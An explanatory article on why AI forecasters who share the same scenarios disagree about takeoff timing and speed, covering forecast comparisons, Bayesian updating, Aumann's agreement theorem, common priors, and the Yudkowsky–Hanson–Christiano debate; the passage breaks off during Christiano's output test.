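# Why forecasters who share the same scenarios disagree about the speed and timing of AI takeoff

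## What takeoff forecasts predict

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which it transforms the economy. Nobody knows whether takeoff will happen, when it would begin or how long it would last, but AI researchers, economists and professional forecasters have tried to estimate all three. The answers matter for planning because a safety law that takes five years to pass does little good if the systems it covers arrive in two.

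A *timeline* is a forecast of the calendar date at which AI reaches a named milestone. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI gets from a named start point to a named end point, measured in calendar time. A *scenario* is a description of how events could go, such as "AI takes over AI research in 2027 and progress then speeds up tenfold", and its *weight* is the probability a forecaster gives it. Two forecasters can accept the same scenarios and agree on what would follow from each, but still make different forecasts because they weight the scenarios differently.

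### Timing and speed

When takeoff starts and how fast it proceeds are separate questions. One way to define takeoff is as the period from human-level AI to a transformed economy. In a hypothetical example, human-level AI could arrive in 2028 or 2050, and in either case the economy could take one year or twenty to transform.

| View | Human-level AI | Years until the economy is transformed | Transformed economy |
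|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and fast | 2028 | 1 | 2029 |
| Soon and slow | 2028 | 20 | 2048 |
| Late and fast | 2050 | 1 | 2051 |
| Late and slow | 2050 | 20 | 2070 |

A forecaster who expects human-level AI to arrive early and takeoff to be slow expects the economy to be transformed only three years sooner than a forecaster who expects a late arrival and a fast takeoff. But the first expects society to live with human-level AI for twenty years before that transformation, while the second expects one year.

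The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects takeoff to be soon and fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. There is also a respectable case that takeoff will be soon but slow. *The future of AI*, an overview of forecasting work by the research institute Epoch AI, includes a July 2026 report on how limits to parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated AI research. If some steps of research have to wait for the results of earlier steps, a million extra virtual researchers cannot do them all at once. Someone might instead expect a late, fast takeoff because they think current methods will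 stall and whatever replaces them will improve very quickly, or a late, slow one because they think AI will stall and then also spread slowly.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect a slow takeoff probably also expect it to start later. Scarce chips and slow experiments, for instance, would hold back research both before and after full automation.

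### Ways of measuring takeoff

The classic measure of takeoff, which Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that roughly matches people across intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotra finds both terms vague, and it is hard to say how far above human level an AI is without naming something it should be able to do.

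The AI Futures Project tries to define the levels precisely by what an AI company would choose. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an "automated coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. These tests are more precise than "human-level", but no company is likely to face such a clear-cut choice, and outsiders may disagree for some time about whether a test has been met.

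A forecaster can expect one milestone earlier than another forecaster does and the next milestone later. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader gave an earlier date than Eli Lifland's for the automated coder and a later date for TED-AI. The commenter therefore expects takeoff, as measured between those two milestones, to start sooner and proceed more slowly than Lifland does.

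Takeoff can also be measured by growth in world output, which statisticians already estimate. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 35 years at 2% growth, just under four years at 20%, and one year at 100%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used output in a 2018 blog post on takeoff, and several later economic models also use it. The drawback is that output lags behind AI progress, because an AI that a company keeps inside its own data centre adds almost nothing to output until somebody puts it to work.

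A third approach measures the time from human-level AI to a visible change in the economy or the physical world. Cotra proposes measuring that change by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She defines a "year of progress" as the average yearly progress over the last 20 years or so, and asks how many of these years these fields would advance in one calendar year.

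The same events can look more or less abrupt depending on the measure. On the fast-takeoff view that Cotra describes, the abilities of AI systems climb quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, and people inside an AI company would see that steady rise. Physical technology hardly speeds up during those years and then advances suddenly, so the change would look abrupt to people outside the company.

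### The same date with different effects

Cotra uses this measure to explain why people who worry about AI catastrophe and people who don't still disagree as much as ever on policy, even though both groups now often give similar, short timelines to AGI. She thinks many of the unworried expect AGI soon but believe it will be a very long time before AI transforms the real world.

In Cotra's thought experiment, AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those physical fields sometime in 2028. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, then needs months, weeks or even days to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. On the view that specialists call slow, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines have automated the physical work too, from chip-making upwards. The world still becomes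 unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science will make research only modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

Forecasters who give the same answer about human-level AI can still disagree by decades about when later technology will arrive. A forecaster who predicts fifty years of progress per calendar year from 2028 expects technology a century ahead of 2028's by 2030. One who predicts a year and a half of progress per calendar year expects it around 2095.

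Much of the policy dispute depends on how large a lead in weapons a country would gain from a lead in AI. If a six-month lead in AI produced a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could impose its will on the rest, and a delay of a year or two would be very valuable. Neither conclusion follows if the same six months produced a lead of only nine months in weapons.

Cotra is guessing at what the sceptics believe, and she says so. There is some direct evidence that informed people disagree on the point. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments). The survey asked for conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a given scenario came about. METR asked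 because some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy and others doubt it. Eighteen respondents are too few to show how common each view is.

### Current forecasts and the events behind them

A forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which event it refers to. Multiplier, a blog on AI, argued in June 2026 that the most useful date to forecast is when people will face the most important decisions about AI, regardless of what the systems can do by then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other events people have in mind, including AI taking over AI research, some impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. People also use "AGI" to mean different things. Cotra thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder than others do, which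 makes their takeoff from AGI to superintelligence look longer than it really is.

The table gives recent forecasts from the AI Futures Project and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a large panel of experts and superforecasters. The figures from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) come from a survey run from 20 April to 11 May.

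| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028 (medians) | None |
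| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (medians) | That this happens before 2100, which both groups think 80% likely |

One group expects the decisive moment in 2027 and another in 2050, but a good part of that gap arises because they are forecasting different events. The Institute's AGI must be on sale, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. More than half of the panel must then agree that it exists. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to master one occupation, inside one company. Even among the Institute's own experts, the median forecast moves by twenty years, from 2030 to 2050, when the question changes from eight-hour software tasks to AGI.

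The conditions also shift the dates. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the typical expert reaches an even chance in the 2050s or early 2060s. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians from two questions. The AI Futures forecast leaves out futures in which governments or companies deliberately hold AI back. The team settled on this condition only recently. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they had not been clear about whether their earlier forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, and that some of them had assumed the opposite of what their published notes implied.

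TED-AI is the fairest comparison with the Institute's AGI, and the difference between these two definitions explains much less of the gap in forecasts. TED-AI requires more skill, since it must beat the top experts. AGI requires a commercial product, a price limit and a panel's assent, which might add some years but probably not decades. Yet the AI Futures forecasters give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the typical expert gives AGI roughly 20% by 2039. Most of that gap seems to reflect real disagreement about the pace of progress.

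Some of the difference may come from when people answered. The Institute's survey closed six months before METR reported, on 5 November, that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Lifland and colleagues give that report as the biggest single reason for their new dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply. The date of a forecast also matters over longer periods. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period, according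 to a graph by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Forecasters also disagree about the same event. The AI Futures authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz disagrees slightly, putting the chance at somewhat under 50%.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

All these forecasters are uncertain, and a single year does not show how uncertain they are. A full forecast spreads probability over many years. Its *median* is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and its *mode* is the single most probable year. In AI timelines, the mode usually comes before the median because the event cannot happen earlier than now but could happen much later, which gives the distribution a long right tail. The AI Futures Project also attributes the tail to an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and the research workforce,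 which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

A forecast's mode and median can differ by years. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The title of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that his team published in April 2025, also refers to a mode, though many readers took it for a flat prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, while his median had moved to 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later.

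The width of a forecaster's distribution shows that person's uncertainty, while disagreement is a difference between people's distributions. Either can exist without the other, since two forecasters may hold identical, very wide distributions or narrow ones that do not overlap. When researchers pool many people's forecasts, the variance of the pooled distribution equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. If two people's means are ten years apart and each forecast has a standard deviation of five years, these two parts are equal.

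*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, about half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if every expert on the panel adopted the same average forecast, about half of the spread would remain.

These forecasts contain two kinds of spread that are easy to confuse. The Institute reports a range of 2039 to 2065 around its experts' median of 2050, which describes how unsure a typical expert is. The 35–65% range for TED-AI appears to span the AI Futures authors' individual probabilities, and so measures how much colleagues who work from the same model still disagree.

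## How the same scenarios get different probabilities

A list of scenarios describes what could happen, but not how likely each scenario is. Two forecasters who share the same list can differ by tens of percentage points on whether superintelligence will arrive by a given date, just because they weight the scenarios differently.

### Scenario weights

If the scenarios on a list exclude each other and together cover every possibility, the probability of an event is a weighted sum:

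P(event) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *w* is the weight of a scenario, each *p* is the probability of the event if that scenario happens, and the weights add up to 100%. In the invented example below, two forecasters use the same three scenarios and the same *p* for each.

| Scenario | Chance of superintelligence by 2035 in this scenario | First forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's weight |
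|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research before 2030 and greatly speeds it up | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| AI keeps improving at about its recent pace | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Progress stalls | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall chance** | | **54%** | **22%** |

The first forecaster's total probability of superintelligence by 2035 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 54%. The second's is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 22%. They would both give it the same probability if they knew which scenario they were in.

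Weights affect the overall probability only to the extent that the conditional forecasts differ between scenarios. If the three conditional forecasts were 50%, 45% and 40%, the same two sets of weights would give 47% and 43%, and the forecasters wouldn't need to settle their dispute about weights. Forecasters can also agree on the weights but differ in their conditional forecasts. Nobody can tell from the overall probabilities alone which difference caused a disagreement, so forecasters who want to find out have to publish both their weights and their conditional forecasts.

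### Updating on evidence

A forecaster's weights depend on a prior, which is the probability before some piece of evidence, and on how the forecaster reads that evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1:4 mean one chance for and four against, or a probability of 20%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if takeoff will be fast than if it will be slow.

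Suppose one person starts at odds of 1:4 for fast takeoff and another at 1:1, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of fast takeoff. The first moves to 2:4, or 33%, and the second to 2:1, or 67%. After five independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, each has multiplied their odds by 2⁵, or 32.

| Observations | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
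|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| One | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| Five | 89% | 97% | 8 |

The first observation slightly widens the gap between their probabilities, and the gap becomes small only after a good deal of evidence has pointed the same way. The second person's odds stay four times the first's throughout, but near 100%, a fourfold difference in odds is a small difference in probability.

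This convergence depends on both people interpreting the evidence the same way. Suppose instead that the person who started at 50% regards every observation as neutral, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and stays at 50%. The other person rises from 20% to 50% after two observations and then to 89%, which leaves them 39 points apart. If the person who started at 20% sees the evidence as neutral instead, the gap grows from 30 points to 77.

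Both forecasters have done the arithmetic correctly. Someone who thinks that AI companies train their systems on problems much like those in the tests would expect scores to rise whether or not a fast takeoff was coming, and so would learn little from the rise. People can also disagree about how many observations they have seen. Five scores that rise because of one new training method are closer to one observation than to five. If the starting odds are 1:4 and each observation doubles them, counting the scores as one observation gives a probability of 33%, while counting them as five gives 89%.

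Economists have modelled disagreements that survive shared evidence. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) starts from the observation that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and keep disagreeing even when they all know they disagree. *Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree* (Zimper, 2007) models people who learn with an optimistic or pessimistic bias. Their beliefs can settle at different values even when they receive the same information, and those values are generally not the true probabilities.

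### Sources of difference

Forecasters often take their starting probability from a reference class, a set of past cases they consider comparable. Someone who compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked, will start with a low probability of fast takeoff. Someone who compares it with the game of Go, where programs went from strong amateur play to beating the world's best players within a few years, will start higher. In a debate about takeoff, the economist Robin Hanson reasoned from past accelerations in economic growth, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned from the evolution of human intelligence. AI resembles all of these cases in some ways, and forecasters have no agreed rule for choosing among them.

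Forecasters also differ in how much they trust the same evidence. A forecaster who distrusts METR's November report on Anthropic because outsiders cannot check all of its evidence would give the report a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 than Lifland and colleagues did.

People who build a mathematical model of AI progress must decide how much to trust it. Suppose a model gives fast takeoff a 60% chance and a forecaster's judgement without the model gives 20%. A forecaster who puts 80% weight on the model ends up at 52%, while one who puts 25% on it ends up at 30%. AI Futures, for instance, adjusts its model's output by judgement before settling on a forecast.

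There may also be scenarios that nobody has thought to list. Suppose the first forecaster in the table of scenarios reserves 20% for these and shrinks the other weights in proportion. The listed scenarios then contribute 80% of the original 54%, or about 44 points. The overall probability of superintelligence by 2035 is 46% if it has a 10% chance in the unlisted scenarios, and 54% if it has a 50% chance. Both chances are hard to defend because nobody can say what the unlisted scenarios are. The way a list divides the possibilities may also bias people's weights.

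Finally, some forecasters have information that others lack. Staff at an AI company may use a system for months before outsiders hear about it. Unlike the other sources of disagreement, this one should shrink when forecasters share their estimates, even if they aren't allowed to reveal what they know, because others can infer something about the evidence from an honest estimate.

### The agreement theorem

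*Agreeing to disagree politically* illustrates this with a coin game. Two players each toss the same coin ten times in private and then announce how likely they think heads is on the next toss. For a numerical example, suppose both players start as if they had already seen one head and one tail. One gets eight heads and announces 75% (9 out of 12), while the other gets three and announces 33% (4 out of 12). Each can work out from the other's announcement how many heads the other got, so both now know there were 11 heads in 20 tosses, and both say 55% (12 out of 22).

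In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their *posteriors* for an event are *common knowledge*, then those posteriors are equal. A posterior is a person's probability after taking account of everything they know. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that both people revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

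To see why it holds, suppose it were common knowledge that one forecaster gives fast takeoff a 30% probability and another gives it 60%. In every possible situation where this is common knowledge, the first forecaster has private evidence that leads from the shared prior to 30%. The average probability of fast takeoff across all these situations, weighted by that prior, must therefore be 30%. The same reasoning about the second forecaster makes the same average 60%, which is a contradiction.

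The two forecasters do not have to begin with common knowledge. If they keep announcing their revised estimates, the estimates eventually stop changing, and at that point they must match. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that bringing the estimates within ε of each other, with a chance δ of failure, takes on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. About a thousand short messages would bring two people within ten percentage points of each other with 90% probability, however much each knew at the start.

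Real conversations don't go this way. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. In practice, Alice might hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. If they were Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, because she had already taken account of whatever led him to say 5% when she gave her own estimate. More generally, *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) showed that people with a common prior cannot publicly predict in which direction someone else will disagree with them. AI forecasters can easily do this. For example, the AI Futures forecasters could have announced with great confidence that the Forecasting Research Institute's next panel would give later dates than theirs.

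### Which assumptions fail

Real forecasters do not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions, but several of these can be relaxed, as Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) explains. The two people do not need to know each other's exact estimates, as long as they are mutually aware that one person's estimate is at least as high as the other's. They do not need to be certain that they heard each other correctly or that both are honest, since a small doubt about either justifies only a small disagreement. They can even have many biases, provided that each has a "rational core" that tries to correct for them, as a sensible chief executive discounts reports from unreliable staff.

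The exception is the common prior. Suppose that, in the coin game, the second player starts as if they had already seen a hundred tosses, half of them heads. After both players learn that there were 11 heads in 20 tosses, the first says 55% and the second says 51%. More discussion will not bring them closer, because they have no information left to exchange.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that Aumann's theorem is more fragile than its usual statement suggests. He shows that the proof uses four assumptions which that statement leaves out. People must commonly know what their shared prior is, that they all update on it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior, update properly and commonly know each other's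 probabilities, but still disagree because one of these further assumptions is slightly weaker.

The coin game shows why players need to know each other's priors. After three heads, the player with the hundred imaginary tosses announces 48%. An opponent who wrongly believes that they share a prior will infer about five heads instead of three. Similarly, when AI forecasters see someone give a median of 2050, they usually cannot tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from that person's prior. These doubts are large, so Cowen and Hanson's point that small doubts justify only small disagreements is not much help here.

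*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a computer science paper, replaces the assumption of a common prior with calibration, which means, for example, that when someone gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. This works when people make many predictions and learn the results. Takeoff will happen once at most, so nobody can check whether forecasters are calibrated on it.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Aaronson points out that two people who ignored their evidence and both said 50% would agree without exchanging any messages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists it as an open question under what conditions even Bayesians who exchange estimates properly will agree on an estimate that is also roughly correct.

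### Whether people should share a prior

The usual argument for a common prior is that differences in belief should come only from differences in information. Cowen and Hanson give the example of two witnesses to a crime. It would be disturbing if their honest beliefs about who did it depended on personal traits that had nothing to do with the crime.

Aaronson asks where a difference in priors could come from. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers or careers, then they had the same prior before that, and their teachers and careers are further experiences to learn from. The same is true of any earlier influence, until the only difference left is in their genes. But genes cannot contain a detailed opinion on every disputed topic, and someone who knew that other genes would have given them the opposite opinion might reasonably trust their own opinion less.

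Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, formalizes this argument by considering what people should believe about how they got their priors. If someone thinks that they could just as easily have received another person's prior, and the other person theirs, then the two priors should be the same. By this argument, a forecaster who believes "I would give fast takeoff 5% if I had trained as an economist" needs a reason to think that their actual training is a better guide to takeoff than training in economics would have been.

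A critic in *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* replies that someone born in the Dark Ages would have held many less reasonable beliefs, but we do not have to take those beliefs seriously just because we might have been born then. Hanson accepts that people can dismiss a crazy upbringing, but says his main aim was to show that sane people who all regard each other as sane should not agree to disagree. His point seems right, but it leaves plenty of room for dispute over whether a career in economics or in machine learning gives the sounder view of takeoff.

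Others doubt that assuming a common prior makes sense at all. Stephen Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both from the individual. One answer is that events can show that a probability was badly wrong, but not that a preference for tea was. Faruk Gul objects in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that a model of people's current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, may give no meaning to an earlier stage when they held the prior. Aumann recognised that his result could count as evidence against common priors, because people who respect each other's opinions do keep disagreeing.

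Cowen and Hanson suspect that most disagreement comes from each person's prior belief that they reason better than other people. A person's mood, or how they first heard about a topic, shifts their opinion, and confidence in their own reasoning then keeps them from revising it. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest, by which they mean that people object to this self-regard in others but allow it in themselves, not that anyone is lying.

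They have little evidence that almost everyone does this. They calculate that if one academic in ten thousand were free of the fault and each academic had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs of academics should have stopped disagreeing in this way. They know of no such pairs, but they admit that this is hard to establish, and they do not report a systematic search.

This pattern is easy to imagine in AI forecasting. People who expect a fast takeoff can say that sceptics haven't used the latest systems, and sceptics can say that believers spend their time with people who profit from excitement about AI. Either criticism may be fair, but a forecaster who relies on one should first check whether an equally good criticism applies to their own side.

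### Whether evidence permits more than one answer

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether the same evidence can make more than one probability reasonable. Those who say no accept the Uniqueness Thesis. As Lederman states it, if someone is fully rational in taking a certain attitude to a claim, anyone with the same total evidence who takes a different attitude is less than fully rational. The opposite view is called permissivism.

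The main argument for Uniqueness is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permitted both 20% and 60% as the probability of fast takeoff. A forecaster could then choose between them by tossing a coin and be no less reasonable. This seems wrong, because forecasters study the evidence to find out which answer it supports. It is also hard to see why someone should insist on 60% while admitting that 20% would be equally reasonable.

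Permissivists can point out that some scientists discuss a theory for decades, know one another's arguments thoroughly and still give it different probabilities. Jurors can debate honestly through a long trial and still disagree about whether the defendant is guilty. If all of these people but one are irrational, then hardly anyone is rational about hard questions. Defenders of Uniqueness must also believe that there is exactly one correct starting probability for something like fast takeoff, although nobody knows what it is or how to calculate it.

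Defenders of Uniqueness can use Lederman's work to answer the argument from experts. Rational people could share the one correct prior and still disagree if it was not common knowledge that they shared it. Years of disagreement about AI therefore do not prove that the evidence permits several answers. A more modest version of Uniqueness covers only people with similar training, such as scientists in the same field, whose training might have given them the same prior. This version gives little reason to expect agreement about takeoff, because the forecasters come from machine learning, economics and forecasting tournaments.

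Full permissivism, which puts no limits on priors, is hard to accept because, as Cowen and Hanson point out, it would put almost no limits on beliefs either. Someone who gave a 99% chance to superintelligence arriving next Tuesday could appeal to an unusual prior. Most people would call that belief unreasonable, so they already accept some limits on priors. A moderate permissivist might say that the evidence rules out both 1% and 99% for fast takeoff but permits a wide range of probabilities in between.

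If Uniqueness is true, at least one of the forecasters at 54% and 22% has made an error, and it makes sense to keep looking for it through discussion. If permissivism is true, they may still disagree after correcting every error.

### Moving towards a peer

In this literature, a *peer* is someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. Some philosophers think that people who discover that a peer disagrees with them should move much closer to the peer's view. Others think they may sometimes keep their original view.

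A standard example supports changing your estimate when an equally able person disagrees. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Before they started, each would have agreed that if their answers differed, they were equally likely to have made the mistake. Nothing has happened since to change that, and the fact that an answer is your own is not evidence that it is correct. Each should therefore become much less confident until they have checked the sum. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen 2014) opens with a related complaint from John Stuart Mill that people readily admit they are fallible but rarely take precautions against it.

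The case for standing firm is that the original evidence still counts after a peer disagrees. Suppose one forecaster has correctly judged that some test results are weak evidence about takeoff, and a peer has wrongly treated them as strong evidence. If both adopt the average of their probabilities, the one who reasoned well becomes less accurate, and the quality of their reasoning no longer affects their final estimates.

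That argument is sound for someone who has reasoned well, but the peer feels equally sure of having done so. The restaurant example is persuasive because the friends have done many sums before, which gives them good independent grounds for thinking they are equally reliable. Takeoff forecasters have no such record, so they can dispute whether they are peers. Cowen and Hanson note that when two witnesses agree about whose eyesight is better, they can also agree about how much to rely on each. Otherwise, they have to settle whose eyesight is better before they can settle their original dispute.

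It is also unclear what counts as the middle between two forecasts. If one person gives fast takeoff a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the average of their probabilities is about 26%. Another common way of averaging, taking the square root of the product of their odds, gives a probability of about 9%.

Forecasters who adjust towards one another can also mislead outsiders, because ten people who have all moved towards the same average may look like ten independent sources. One contributor to *Ingroup deference*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should rarely make decisions with probabilities they have adjusted towards other people's, and that the right kind of probability depends on its use. The contributor compares this to a startup founder who pursues an idea that others think is unlikely to work. The comparison is less helpful to a government choosing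 a safety law, which needs the best overall estimate available. Forecasters can serve both purposes by publishing both the probability they reached on their own and the one they hold after considering other people's views.

### Ranges of probabilities

Some critics of AI forecasts think giving a single probability is misleading. They think a forecaster who hesitates between 40% and 50%, with no reason to prefer either, should say "40 to 50%".

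This *imprecise probability* differs from ordinary uncertainty. A forecaster with a median of 2035 and an 80% interval from 2028 to 2060 is very unsure when AI will reach a milestone, but still gives a precise median. A forecaster with imprecise probabilities might say only that the median lies between 2032 and 2040.

The best argument for ranges is that people learn to make fine distinctions through feedback. A weather forecaster who says 40% on some days and 50% on others soon finds out whether the difference means anything. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence, so a forecaster's feeling that 40% is slightly better than 50% may carry no information. Critics who argue this way can still say that a median of 2060 is unreasonably late, for example, while refusing to choose between two dates that are closer together.

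The forecaster updates as before, but applies Bayes' rule to every probability in the range. Someone who starts between 20% and 50% and sees five observations with a likelihood ratio of 2 ends up between 89% and 97%. But if they are unsure how to read the evidence and think each likelihood ratio could be anything from 1 to 2, they end up between 20% and 97%. Although they have more evidence than at the start, their range is now so wide that it is almost useless.

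Supporters of single numbers see this as a serious drawback. They also note that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions, and that a precise model with published assumptions makes it easier for others to see where they disagree. A range can also leave a practical question unanswered. If a government would pass a law only when the chance of superintelligence by 2035 was above 40%, it could not decide from a forecast of 22% to 54% alone. Someone who offers a range might reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a single number would only hide this. The government would still have to decide, so it would need a further rule, such as preparing for the highest probability in the range.

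Using ranges instead of single probabilities does not end the dispute about Uniqueness either. Lederman describes a version of the thesis in which the evidence supports exactly one range, and the agreement theorem then applies to each prior within it. Cowen and Hanson mention a proposal under which two people disagree only if their ranges do not overlap. By that standard, a forecaster who says 20–50% and another who says 40–70% do not disagree, although only the first allows that the chance might be as low as 20%.

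## The debate over fast and slow takeoff: Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

In a 2008 blog debate, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how quickly AI would transform the world. Paul Christiano later took Hanson's side and debated Yudkowsky at length in 2021. All three expected AI to change the world enormously, but they disagreed about whether weaker AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived.

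### The 2008 debate

Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, as farming and industry did. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains that each invention of the industrial revolution gave people something to build on, so gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The economy changed greatly over several decades, but there was no single moment when it industrialised. On this view, AI will also come from many people improving many technologies over a long time.

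Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Once researchers had built a roughly human-like AI, they could run it on more computers, and it could help design its own successor. Each successor would be better at designing the next.

Yudkowsky did not trust growth trends as a guide to this process, because human researchers had set the pace of every past trend. His 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses computer chips as an example. The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling about every 18 months, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected that to continue even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagined chip designers whose minds ran a million times faster than ours. He thought it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to double the number of transistors, since they would need only about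 47 seconds if thinking were the only thing that took time.

Chip designers also have to wait for factories and experiments, so the real figure would be much longer than 47 seconds. The example still shows that a trend can break when something other than people does the research. Yudkowsky and Christiano later argued about how suddenly AI will become able to do that research, which the example does not show.

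Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be software copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten considers his position less relevant now because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. But his comparison with earlier economic change does not depend on brain copying, so Christiano could use it without accepting the rest of Hanson's position.

Yudkowsky believes that events since 2008 have supported his view over Hanson's. He says that Hanson expected smooth progress in separate specialised areas, with close competitors in each. Against this, he cites AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many kinds of task. He thinks that events turned out even further from Hanson's view than he himself had predicted, and counts that as his own mistake. GPT-3 was good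 evidence against the idea that AI would stay specialised, but weaker evidence about the speed of takeoff, because an AI that does many things can still improve gradually.

### Christiano's output test

Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff speeds* expressed the gradual view as a prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Takeoff is slow if this happens, and fast if output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four. He similarly predicted that output would double in eight years before it doubled in two.

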